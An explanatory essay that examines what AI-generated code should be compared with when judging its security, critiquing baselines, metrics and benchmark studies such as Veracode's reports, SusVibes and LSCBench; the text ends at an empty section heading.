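# What AI-generated code should be compared with when judging its security

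## Three things AI-generated code can be compared with

AI-generated code is code that a language model writes in response to a request, usually in ordinary language. People use such models to finish lines of code, write single functions and build whole applications. Like code that people write, AI-generated code can contain security flaws, and researchers have published many counts of how often it does. A count alone does not show whether AI has made software less secure, because that depends on the baseline, which is what the AI's code is compared with. The baseline could be the work of a security expert, the work of an ordinary developer in a hurry, or no program at all.

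### One login page

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI for a website where customers can register, log in and save a payment card. The AI's code handles passwords well. It adds a random value, called a salt, to each password so that two customers with the same password end up with different entries. It then puts the salted password through a hash function (a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to undo) and stores the result instead of the password. A draft standard from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, requires servers to do both. The draft also rules out hash functions designed for speed, even if they are otherwise sound, because speed helps a thief guess passwords.

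The page's one flaw is that it does not check where a request came from. A browser will send a form to any site that a web page tells it to, so a malicious page can submit forms to the shop in a visitor's name. *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide on MDN, a documentation site for web developers, explains the attack with a bank. A customer who is still logged in to her bank opens the attacker's page, which submits a hidden transfer form. The request includes her cookie, the small piece of data by which the bank's server recognises her, so the server makes the transfer. The usual defence is a token, a value the attacker cannot guess, which the site puts in its own forms and checks when a form comes back.

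Login forms allow the reverse attack, in which the attacker's page submits the attacker's *own* user name and password, and the victim then uses the attacker's account without knowing it. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) first described it. In one of the paper's examples, a dishonest merchant logs a customer into the merchant's PayPal account, and the customer, meaning to pay, adds her credit card to it. A shop that saves payment cards is vulnerable to a similar attack. According to Barth and colleagues, developers often forget the defence on login forms because a token normally belongs to a user's session, and no session exists before login.

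A security expert would have written a better page, with one fewer flaw than the AI's. Salted password hashing and protection against forged requests are both ordinary precautions. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on AI-generated web applications, includes both in its one-paragraph list of security requirements.

A rushed freelancer might have stored the passwords as plain text and also left out the token, which would make the AI's page better. But a freelancer working in Django, a web framework with built-in support for such tokens, might have protected the form with a single tag and then hashed the passwords badly. Each page would then have one flaw, and the ranking would depend on whether a stolen database or a forged login is the greater worry. Without knowing what freelancers actually do, one can only say that the AI's page is perhaps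 better.

Another owner could not have afforded a freelancer and would have kept taking orders by telephone. For that shop, the page creates a new way to attack customers, and its good password storage protects passwords that the shop would not otherwise have collected.

### Words for flaws and for ways of finding them

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker could use, such as the missing token on the shop's login page. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of types of flaw, in which the missing token belongs under CWE-352, cross-site request forgery. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) is a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in specific products. For example, CVE-2020-29380 concerns the use of an unencrypted protocol. MITRE, the American organisation that maintains the CWE list, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that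 one CWE entry can apply to many CVE records.

The shop's page will probably never have a CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) reserve these numbers for vulnerabilities that someone has publicly disclosed or is expected to disclose publicly, and someone would first have to examine the page to find one. The rules also advise against assigning numbers to products that were never publicly available, such as a staff rota that only employees can open. A count of CVE records is therefore a poor guide to the security of small private programs, whether people or AI systems wrote them.

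Researchers look for flaws in two main ways. Static analysis searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, for example by flagging every call to an outdated hash function. Dynamic analysis runs the code and watches for violations, for example by sending the running login page a form from another site to see whether the page accepts it. This kind of testing has few false alarms, if any, according to *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST. But it can only catch flaws that its test cases trigger.

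The choice of method could decide the result for the shop's page. MITRE's *CWE-352* entry rates automated static analysis as of limited use against forged requests. Each application has its own unwritten policy about which requests an outsider may trigger, such as a keyword search but not a change of password, and that policy is hard to work out from the code alone. The same entry rates scanners that probe a running website as highly effective. So a study that used only a static tool might well report no flaw in the shop's page. If AI systems and people tend to make different kinds of mistake, a tool that misses one kind will also skew the comparison in favor of whichever side makes it.

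### The expert, typical and no-code baselines

The expert baseline is code that people skilled in security have written or repaired. The typical baseline is code that ordinary developers write under ordinary time pressure. The no-code baseline is the case where nobody would have written the code without AI.

A baseline can differ from the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if nobody had used the AI tool. At a bank with its own security engineers, the AI may have replaced code that an expert would have written, but this is seldom the case elsewhere. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent and growing shortage of skilled developers, especially in security-critical work, and gives it as a reason organisations turn to AI tools. Where no expert was available, an expert baseline doesn't measure the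 harm caused by using the AI, but it still shows how much better the code could be. That is useful to a company training a model or a buyer setting a minimum standard.

Measuring that harm requires separating two kinds of AI-generated code. Substituted code replaces code that a person would have written, as when the shop owner had a freelancer lined up and cancelled. It should be compared with what that person would have produced, which is usually the typical baseline and occasionally the expert one. Additional code would not exist without the AI, as when the owner would otherwise have stayed with the telephone, so it should be compared with the no-code baseline.

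Nobody can tell from the code alone which sort it is. *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code* (Dora, Lunkad and colleagues, 2025) describes people with minimal programming skill making websites from short text prompts within minutes. Presumably many of those sites are additional, but some of their makers would otherwise have paid a developer, and the files would look the same. The same login page, with the same missing token, can be an improvement at one shop and a new hazard at another. A single project can also contain both sorts, as when a developer finishes the login page in an afternoon instead of a week and spends the rest of the week on a customer forum that nobody had planned.

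Having no code can also carry risk. A shop without a website may keep its customers' details in a spreadsheet that half the staff can open. Or the owner may sign up with a ready-made online shop, whose engineers wrote a login page long ago and probably included the token. The AI-generated page should then be compared with something close to the expert's, even though nobody would otherwise have written this particular page.

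### Failure rate, flaws per line and total flaws

Studies measure insecurity in different ways that are easy to confuse. The failure rate is the share of programs or tasks in which a study finds at least one flaw. Density is the number of flaws per line of code. The total is the number of flaws in all existing code, either in one company or everywhere.

These measures can move in opposite directions. A page counts as a failure whether it has one flaw or ten, so if a newer model fixes nine of the ten, the density and the total both fall while the failure rate stays the same. Density can also fall if a model writes longer programs than a person would for the same job, with more comments and error messages. The extra lines are mostly harmless, so they lower the density even if the same token is missing. The model can even add flaws and still look better per line if it adds harmless lines faster.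 But a longer program has more places where something can go wrong, so the failure rate may rise as the density falls.

The total number of flaws can rise while both the rate and the density fall, or fall while they rise, because it also depends on how much software there is. If every AI-written login page is a little safer than a freelancer's by both rate and density, but thousands of shops that had no login page now get one, the total goes up. A company that uses AI to replace a dozen old login pages with one short shared page may end up with fewer flaws overall, even if the new page has more flaws per line.

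When AI-generated code is compared with no code at all, the only useful measure is the total number of vulnerabilities. A program that nobody wrote has no lines and cannot be tested, so it has no vulnerability density or failure rate to compare, but its total is zero. Even a very low failure rate therefore cannot show that additional code is harmless.

Even the total only counts flaws and doesn't measure how serious they are. Jost and colleagues, for example, score each program in their experiment from zero to five, with one point for each kind of flaw the developer avoided. A program loses one point for storing passwords in plain text and one for lacking a defence against forged requests. This is a sensible way to compare groups of developers, but if a shop's database leaks, the plain-text passwords do more harm than the missing defence. Net risk, the change in total expected harm after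 subtracting what would have happened anyway, also depends on what each flaw exposes and how likely anyone is to attack it.

### How a study's design sets its baseline

Every study that judges AI-generated code has a baseline, even if it doesn't state one. That baseline depends on who wrote the human code, how the researchers chose the tasks, and what they excluded before counting.

The experiment by Jost and colleagues used a task very like the shop's website. Participants had to write functions for registration and login, and then for adding and deleting links. The researchers hired developers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, paid each of them $60 and gave them two days to hand in the code. One group worked without AI, so its code is more or less a typical baseline. That code may be slightly more secure than usual, since the researchers asked everybody to pay attention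 to security and a hurried client might not.

Who wrote the human code can matter even more when there are few authors. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026), which proposes a framework for fairer comparisons, points to an earlier study in which one person wrote all the human code. Calling that person's code a "human baseline" doesn't tell readers whether the person was an expert.

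The choice of tasks narrows the comparison further. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) concerns scripts that set up servers automatically. Its human-written sample is 119 scripts from a community repository, all for installing the web server Apache Tomcat. The researchers picked Tomcat partly because enough human-written scripts for it already existed. This is a reasonable way to get a comparison, and it gives something like a typical baseline, at least for people willing to publish their scripts. But it also limits the comparison to a task people were already doing without AI, so it leaves out scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

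The effect of filtering participants is less visible. Jost and colleagues removed seven people from the group without AI because they had used AI tools despite instructions. Keeping them would have blurred the comparison, so the decision is easy to defend. But the baseline now describes developers who are able and willing to work without AI, and they become less typical as AI tools spread.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that benchmark studies of security typically analyse generated code without a matched human-written set. Such studies still compare the code with a standard. Dora and colleagues, for example, checked AI-written login systems against a long list of good practices, with password hashing and request tokens as separate items. Marking a program down for each missing item compares it with an expert who forgets nothing, which is the strictest form of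 the expert baseline. Even competent developers fall short of it. Barth and colleagues observed that sites which used tokens correctly elsewhere often overlooked their login forms.

Other studies compare AI-generated code with other AI-generated code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* compares two versions of each application, requested with identical prompts except that one included a paragraph of security requirements. This design can isolate the effect of the paragraph, but it includes none of the three baselines. Even a large improvement would not show whether either version was safer than a freelancer's work or than having no application.

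## Tests that report a failure rate with no human comparison

Many of the best-known figures on insecure AI-generated code come from experiments that test only AI models. Researchers give a model a set of programming tasks, check the answers for security flaws, and report the failure rate.

### Tasks with room for a flaw

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. They wrote 89 scenarios, most of them based on MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous types of flaw. Each scenario was an unfinished program that could introduce a particular flaw if completed in an obvious way. Copilot offered up to 25 completions for each. The team checked the results with CodeQL, a static analysis tool from GitHub, and by hand where CodeQL was inadequate.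 About 40% of the 1,689 usable programs were vulnerable.

That average covers a wide range. In two scenarios about storing passwords, 35 of 40 completions were vulnerable, often because they used an outdated hash function. In another, about redirecting visitors only to a permitted domain, all 18 were safe. The surrounding code also affected the results. In one task, the risk was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Of Copilot's 25 completions, 6 were vulnerable. That fell to 0 of 18 when the researchers put a safe database function elsewhere in the file, and rose to 17 of 18 when they put in an unsafe one.

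The 40% is therefore an average over scenarios that one team wrote. NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans*, an announcement from the university where some of the researchers worked, limits the figure to "certain tasks where security is crucial". The title compares Copilot with people, but the experiment included no human-written completions. In the announcement, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of the researchers, compared the figure with his own expectations and said it was a little higher.

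Copilot has changed completely since 2021, but the design of the test is still in use. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, each a single function with part of its code missing and a comment explaining what the missing part should do. The model can fill the gap safely or unsafely, and the prompt does not mention security. There are five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. The flaws are SQL injection; weak cryptography; cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that lets it run as a program in other people's browsers; and log injection, in which a user's text forges entries in a program's records.

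Veracode, which sells security testing, uses its own static analysis tool to judge the code that models write. In 2025 it tested more than 100 models, which produced insecure code in 45% of tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave a failure rate of 44%, and the best model that summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of its tasks. Models did well on weak cryptography and SQL injection, with pass rates of 87% and 83%, and very badly on cross-site scripting (15%) and log injection (12%). Each flaw has the same number of tasks, but these four pass rates average about 49%, while a 44% failure rate implies 56%, so the overall and per-flaw figures presumably cover different sets of models.

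Veracode's explanation for the 85% failure rate on cross-site scripting is that the models lacked information they needed. A safe database query is the right choice wherever the data came from, but text on a web page needs neutralising only if an outsider could have supplied it, and the function in the task does not show whether that is so. A person given only that function would also have to guess. At work, she could check the other files, and so could a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests its work with little supervision. However, Veracode's tests used raw models rather than agents, according to its report *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

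The latest results, which Veracode (2026) reported at the end of October 2026, are better. The average pass rate was 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) points out that nearly all of the gain was in one type of flaw. Pass rates for cryptography and SQL injection hardly moved, and the rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%, so by elimination the gain must have been in log injection.

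### Why the rates run from 12% to 56%

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the Copilot study, warned that the study's programs were synthetic test cases and that the share of unsafe code might differ in practice. The share does seem to be lower in public code. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for files that credited an AI tool with words such as "by ChatGPT". They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and dropped 586 in which the search words were not in a comment. CodeQL reported at least one CWE in 12.1% of the rest.

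Most of the gap between 40% and 12% probably comes from the choice of tasks. Nobody selected the GitHub files for their security risk, and a file that draws a chart, for example, handles no passwords. Suppose that serious mistakes are possible in only 30% of files, and that an AI tool makes one in 40% of those. It would then fail in 12% of all files. The 30% is invented, but the example shows that the same tool could produce both results. Different detectors are less likely to explain the gap, since both teams relied mainly on CodeQL.

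The GitHub figure has its own problems. People chose to keep this code and may have corrected it first. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the credit as AI-generated, so a person may have written some of the flawed lines. They also suspect that students and less experienced developers are more likely to leave such credits. Some issues that CodeQL reports under a CWE number, such as failing to close a file, are often closer to untidy code than to security holes.

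In other cases the result depends heavily on the detector. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts in areas such as memory handling and password storage, and found a mean failure rate of 55.8%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not the strongest of the time. Blain and Noiseux used their own detector, COBALT, and they run a company called Cobalt AI. COBALT looks for risky patterns and then, where it can, uses a solver to search for an input that would make the code go wrong.

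A typical finding is C code that reserves memory for *n* four-byte numbers. If the program calculates the size in bytes using 32 bits and *n* is 2^30 + 1, the correct result, 2^32 + 4, doesn't fit and wraps round to 4. The program then reserves only four bytes and writes far beyond them.

In a smaller trial with 250 programs, COBALT flagged 64.8%, while two widely used static tools, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%. CodeQL found none of the proven flaws when it was run on the 90 programs in which the solver had proved one. The measured failure rate for the same code therefore depends heavily on which tool checks it.

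The higher figure may overstate how many programs are exploitable, although Blain and Noiseux make a good case that ordinary tools miss this kind of arithmetic error. *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), also warns that a clean result from static analysis can hide an exploitable flaw. But the solver checks the function alone, so its proof does not show that an attacker could choose *n*. It also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On most current computers, C calculates such a size in 64 bits, so the same *n* would not make it wrap round. In the main test, the solver proved a flaw in 1,055 of 3,500 programs, or 30%, and the rest of the 55.8% depends on pattern matching.

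A failure rate can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the tool. Pearce and colleagues also tested for cross-site scripting and found that only 19% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a figure of 85% for far newer models. Models are unlikely to have become four times worse at this. Pearce and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was. For example, if Copilot passed a visitor's name to a page template that might or might not neutralise it, they counted the code as safe. They also used different scenarios, and only three of them.

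The last source of confusion is the unit of counting. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* counts completions, Veracode counts tasks, and the GitHub study counts whole files, where the 861 with a reported CWE had about five each. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* counts findings per application. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each built 100 web applications with the added paragraph of security requirements and 100 without it. The paragraph cut the number of findings by about a third, from roughly 20 per application to between 13 and 14. The failure rate was 100% either way, because every one of the 400 applications had at least three findings, many of them minor, such as a missing security header.

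With the paragraph, high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. But the agents also installed about twice as many packages (ready-made code from elsewhere), and high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. If all severe findings count equally, the paragraph made things worse. Warnings per package did not rise, though, so the extra warnings came from installing more packages, not worse ones. Some of the packages were unnecessary. The paragraph asked for secure passwords and sessions, so the agents often added login packages to applications that had no users.

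Blain and Noiseux also tried security instructions, but the failure rate fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that a web application's default settings are easy to improve on request, while the memory errors in Blain and Noiseux's C programs hardly changed.

### Flawless code as the baseline

All of these studies implicitly compare AI-generated code with flawless code. Models that fail 45% of Veracode's tasks do worse than a hypothetical programmer who never makes any of the four mistakes tested.

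To tell whether using a model adds risk, one needs to know how often the people it replaces fail the same tasks, as judged by the same detector. A model that fails 45% of the tasks would produce 15 fewer insecure answers per 100 than people who fail 60%, but 15 more than people who fail 30%. Veracode gave its tasks only to models, so its 45% failure rate does not establish whether models are riskier than people.

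It is also unsafe to borrow the missing human failure rate from another study. Researchers have measured how often developers fail on web tasks, but they used different tasks and detectors, and those differences can change the rate several-fold even when the same model wrote the code. Some newer tests, such as SusVibes and LSCBench, start from mistakes that human programmers made, so human code at least plays a part in their design.

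Pearce and colleagues also checked each program only for the flaw that its scenario was about, so some of the 60% that they counted as safe may well have had other flaws. They mention that a bad login function might both allow SQL injection and protect its passwords poorly.

Veracode itself has overstated the result. In its 2026 summary, it says that AI writes about half of all committed code, and that "the same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase". The 44% applies to tasks that the company picked because a flaw was possible. Much of an ordinary codebase has nothing to do with databases, cryptography, logs or visitors' text, and the test doesn't show how often AI gets that code wrong. Veracode sells scanners, so it has an interest in the larger claim, though it also publicised the improvement in October.

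### Ranking models and planning reviews

These tests are still useful for ranking models. If every model gets the same tasks and the same detector, a detector that is too strict or too lenient will affect them all in much the same way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates. In Veracode's summer 2026 table, GPT-5.5 was at 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max at 50%, a gap of about 14 tasks out of 80, which is probably a real difference. But six of the eleven models were between 50% and 53%, a range of about two tasks, which is too small to justify choosing one over another. The order might also change when the models work as agents with access to a whole project.

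Repeating the same tasks can show change over time, as long as the comparison accounts for which models were in each round. Veracode called the 73% in October 2026 a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. The average for the newer models has clearly gone up, but the best score rose by only one percentage point in that year.

These failure rates are perhaps best used as Pearce and colleagues intended, to gauge how closely a developer needs to check the AI's suggestions. For that purpose, the rates for separate flaws are more helpful than the average. A team whose AI writes pages that display customers' comments should check every place where a comment appears. It can spend less time on database queries, though a 17% failure rate is still far too high to skip them.

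The models might do some of this checking themselves. When Blain and Noiseux showed models their own programs with proven flaws and asked for a security review, the models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. But the test included no secure programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

### Code that nobody reviews

It can be reasonable to judge AI-generated code against perfection. If the shop's website allows SQL injection, an attacker can copy the list of customers no matter who wrote the query. If the owner puts the site online without a review, nobody will remove the flaw before customers arrive. The owner needs to know whether the site is safe enough to publish, and knowing that it is no worse than a freelancer's doesn't settle that if freelancers' sites are insecure too. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode, similarly says that AI-generated code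 needs to be treated "like any unreviewed code".

That seems right as a rule for what to publish, but it also rules out the freelancer's unreviewed page. An owner who is going to publish one of the two pages anyway needs to know which is likely to do less harm, and that requires the freelancer's failure rate as well as the AI's.

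## Tests built from mistakes that human programmers made

Measuring how often people fail a set of programming tasks requires hiring programmers, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers have instead taken tasks from the history of public software projects, choosing ones where a programmer is known to have introduced a vulnerability. These tests include human-written code for every task, unlike those by Pearce and colleagues and by Veracode. But because the researchers chose tasks that people had failed, the human code is not representative of what people usually write.

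### From a repaired vulnerability to a task

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 such tasks from 100 Python projects. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and hardly reviewing the code.

One of the tasks comes from Django. When someone logs in, a Django function checks the typed password against the stored hash. Password hashing is deliberately slow, so this takes a noticeable moment. Some accounts have no usable password, for instance because their owners log in through another service. If the function skips the hashing for those accounts, the server responds sooner, and an attacker who times the responses can learn which user names exist. Django's developers fixed this by making the function run the hashing for those accounts too.

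To turn the repair into a task, Zhao and colleagues started with the version of Django from just before it. One AI agent deleted the password function, and another wrote a request for the feature that described what the function should do without mentioning security. The AI under test receives the request and the altered project, and writes the missing function.

Two sets of tests then run on the result. The project's existing functional tests check that the feature works. The security tests check for the old vulnerability, and in most projects the developers wrote them when they fixed it. Five software engineers reviewed the security tests and revised those that only the developers' own solution could pass, so that a different but equally safe one could pass too.

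Before accepting a task, Zhao and colleagues also ran the tests on the human-written code. The version before the repair had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. They began with about 20,000 records of repairs and excluded most of them because the code was not in Python, the repair came without tests, or the old project would no longer run properly.

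Wu, Ge and colleagues used much the same method to build LSCBench (*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, October 2026). It has 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, each used in three tasks, for a total of 450 tasks. The AI rewrites one or more functions in the smallest task, whole files in the next, and a big part of the project in the largest, about 4,100 lines on average.

The security tests in LSCBench attack the running program. Wu and colleagues wrote them because many of the existing tests only searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass by mentioning the repair in a comment. As a check, they pasted the text of each repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which doesn't change how the program runs, and dropped any task whose security test then passed. They also found that a Django test in SusVibes checks whether the code calls a particular helper function,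 so a few safe answers that don't call it may still fail.

### Copilot and 153 old vulnerabilities

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan had tried a simpler version of the method on GitHub Copilot in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022). They wanted a human comparison for the 40% failure rate that Pearce and colleagues had measured. They took 153 vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, each of which a programmer had fixed by changing one place in one file. For each vulnerability, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, and let Copilot continue from there.

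In one case, the original programmer checked that a request included a device number but forgot to check for a target number. Copilot's version checked for both, as the later repair did. In another case, both the original programmer and Copilot left out a check on the input.

Copilot reproduced the human vulnerability in 51 of the 153 cases (33%) and the repair in 39 (25%). Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is "not as bad as human developers" at introducing vulnerabilities, since the humans had introduced one in every case.

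In the remaining 63 cases (41%), Copilot's code matched neither version. Asare and colleagues compared the code with the two human versions, first by exact text and then by asking three programmers which version it resembled. They did not run it. Some of the 63 programs may have avoided the vulnerability in another way. Others may have contained it in a form the programmers did not recognise, or may not have worked at all. The researchers write that they know little about how secure this group is.

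Copilot's rate of repeating the vulnerability therefore lies between 33%, if none of the 63 programs had it, and 75%, if all did. If the 63 split in the same proportions as the other 90, the rate would be 57%. Like Pearce and colleagues, Asare and colleagues checked each program for only one flaw, so even the 39 that matched the repair could have had other flaws.

### What coding agents score

SusVibes and LSCBench largely avoid the problem of unclassified code, because their tests run whatever the AI writes. Since a program that does nothing is usually secure, both count an answer as a success only if it passes the functional tests as well as the security tests.

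Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into a coding agent. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework produced working code most often, in 57.0% of tasks. Its code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions had the vulnerability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in the same framework, had the highest score for working and secure code, at 12.9%.

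Wu and colleagues tested six newer models. The models' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, and it both worked and was secure in 16.4% to 25.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure most often. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so least often, although it had the highest rate of working code.

The 12.9% and 25.1% scores can't be compared to measure progress, because both the tasks and the instructions were different. The prompt in the main SusVibes runs included an instruction to follow best security practices, while the main LSCBench runs did not mention security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the combined score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 or 17 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a more specific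 hint in SusVibes, naming the type of flaw to avoid, its score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

The scores also vary a lot by type of flaw. The six models in LSCBench succeeded in 34% of tasks about memory errors, where the defence is often a simple check that careful programmers include anyway. They succeeded in under 1% of tasks about exposing private information. One of those tasks comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Users can give syft a password, and the vulnerable version printed it in its reports along with the other settings. The repair removed it from the reports. All six models wrote code that printed the password, because the neighbouring code printed every setting and nothing in the request marked the password as secret.

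### Human scores that were fixed in advance

The way these tasks were built also determines how the human code scores on them. For a task to be included, the original code must work but be vulnerable, and the repaired code must work and be secure. The table shows the scores of both versions alongside those of one AI agent from each benchmark.

| Code | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: works and is secure | LSCBench: works | LSCBench: works and is secure |
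|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human code before the repair | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AI agent (Claude 4 Sonnet in SusVibes, Claude Fable 5 in LSCBench) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 25.1% |
| Human code after the repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On security, Claude Fable 5 looks better than the original programmers, who scored zero, and far worse than the people who repaired their code. Neither comparison is fair. The original programmers presumably wrote plenty of secure code, but the researchers left it out. The repairers knew that a vulnerability existed and roughly where it was, while the AI had to realise unprompted that something could go wrong. The repaired code is therefore a baseline set by experts with hindsight, and a security expert writing the feature for the first time might well score below 100%.

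Asare and colleagues base their conclusion on the first of these comparisons. Copilot repeated the vulnerabilities less often than the original programmers, but the original programmers' rate was 100% because the test used only code in which they had made these mistakes. Any programmer who avoided even one of the vulnerabilities would also have done better. The useful comparison is with how often another programmer of ordinary ability would have repeated them.

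### How often a fresh programmer would fail

Some tasks are harder to get right than others. Let *p* be the chance that a programmer picked at random from a group makes the mistake in a given task. The group's ordinary failure rate is the average of *p* over all tasks, written E[*p*].

Suppose that two programmers from this group attempt the same task separately. Both fail with probability *p* × *p*, or *p*², so over all tasks the share in which both fail is E[*p*²]. The original programmer fails in a share E[*p*]. If a benchmark includes only the tasks that the original programmer failed, a fresh programmer's expected failure rate on it is

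E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

For example, a set of 1,000 tasks might include 900 easy ones, where a programmer has a 2% chance of introducing a vulnerability, and 100 hard ones, where the chance is 60%. The original programmers fail 18 of the easy tasks and 60 of the hard ones, for a total of 78, or 7.8%. Those 78 tasks become the benchmark. Different programmers then fail 2% of the 18 easy tasks and 60% of the 60 hard ones, which is about 36 of the 78, or about 47%.

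The fresh programmers in this example are exactly as good as the original ones, but they fail 47% of the benchmark and the original programmers fail 100%. By Asare and colleagues' reasoning, the fresh programmers are "not as bad as human developers", although they are human developers. The failure rates differ because the original programmers' failures were partly bad luck, which the fresh programmers do not repeat.

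The selection effect can also mislead in the opposite direction. Taking 47% as the fresh programmers' ordinary failure rate would overstate it sixfold, because hard tasks make up a tenth of all tasks but about three quarters of the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues write that if users accept AI-generated code once it passes functional tests, it will leave vulnerabilities in the project "around 80% of the time". That holds for tasks like those in SusVibes, but the rate in everyday work is probably much lower.

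The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The formula equals E[*p*] + Var(*p*)/E[*p*], where Var(*p*), the variance, measures how widely *p* is spread. If every task were equally hard, the variance would be zero and fresh programmers would fail the benchmark at their ordinary rate. If everyone failed some tasks and no one failed the others, fresh programmers would fail every task in the benchmark.

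### Evidence that programmers fail on the same things

The mathematics comes from research on safety-critical systems. Engineers had hoped to make these systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and using the majority result. This works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled what happens if they do not. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, their key idea was that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even separately written versions will tend to fail together.

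Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. According to their counts, a program failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average. But on inputs where one of the other programs had failed, the rate works out at about 1.8%, or 26 times as high. The experiment shows that people working separately can get the same things wrong far more often than chance would predict. The factor of 26 doesn't carry over to SusVibes or LSCBench, though, because the experiment counted ordinary errors on single inputs rather than security flaws in whole tasks.

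AI models also tend to fail the same tasks. In LSCBench, the six models failed to write code that was both working and secure in 79% of tasks on average. Wu and colleagues also report how many tasks were solved by no models, by one model, by two, and so on. Based on those counts, when one model fails a task, another fails it 89% of the time. The increase is small only because the average failure rate was already so high.

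A benchmark could also start from mistakes made by AI. Researchers could collect vulnerabilities that Claude had introduced, have someone repair them, and give the same tasks to human programmers. Claude's original code would score 0% for security because every task was chosen for a vulnerability in that code, and the people would almost certainly do better. This would not show that people write safer code than Claude, and for the same reason the existing benchmarks, which start from human mistakes, cannot show that Claude writes safer code than people.

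### Why the benchmark tasks may be harder still

The 47% in the example depends heavily on invented numbers. If programmers fail the hard tasks 90% of the time instead of 60%, their ordinary failure rate rises only from 7.8% to 10.8%, but their rate on the benchmark rises from 47% to 75%. In LSCBench, 72% of Claude Fable 5's working solutions were vulnerable, which would be much worse than fresh programmers if their rate were 47% but slightly better if it were 75%. Copilot's possible range of 33% to 75% is also too wide to show whether it did better or worse than fresh programmers would have.

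There are two reasons to think the real tasks are hard. First, a vulnerability in a well-run project has often got past a reviewer as well as the programmer. If a reviewer misses each vulnerability as often as a programmer introduces it, the fresh programmers' 47% rises to about 59% (E[*p*³]/E[*p*²]). Second, SusVibes draws on projects such as Django, NumPy and TensorFlow, whose developers are probably more careful than most, so a task they got wrong is likely to be difficult for a rushed freelancer too.

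Wu and colleagues took 115 of their 150 vulnerabilities from public CVE records, and in choosing them they also favoured large projects and repairs that changed many files and lines. The other 35 are Java programs that security experts put together from vulnerabilities in their own companies' software. It is unclear whether an ordinary developer wrote the "original" code in these programs.

Another complication is memorization, because both the vulnerable and the repaired versions of public projects may be in a model's training data. Copilot's output was identical to one of the two human versions in 66 of Asare and colleagues' 153 cases. They doubted that memorization could fully explain this, because GitHub had reported that Copilot copied longer passages only about 1% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the newer models. Wu and colleagues' security experts read 120 failed attempts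 and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often rewrote a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A programmer who had never seen the project could not fail in that way, and neither could a model writing something new, so LSCBench may exaggerate how often these models would make the same mistakes in new software.

### The missing attempts by people

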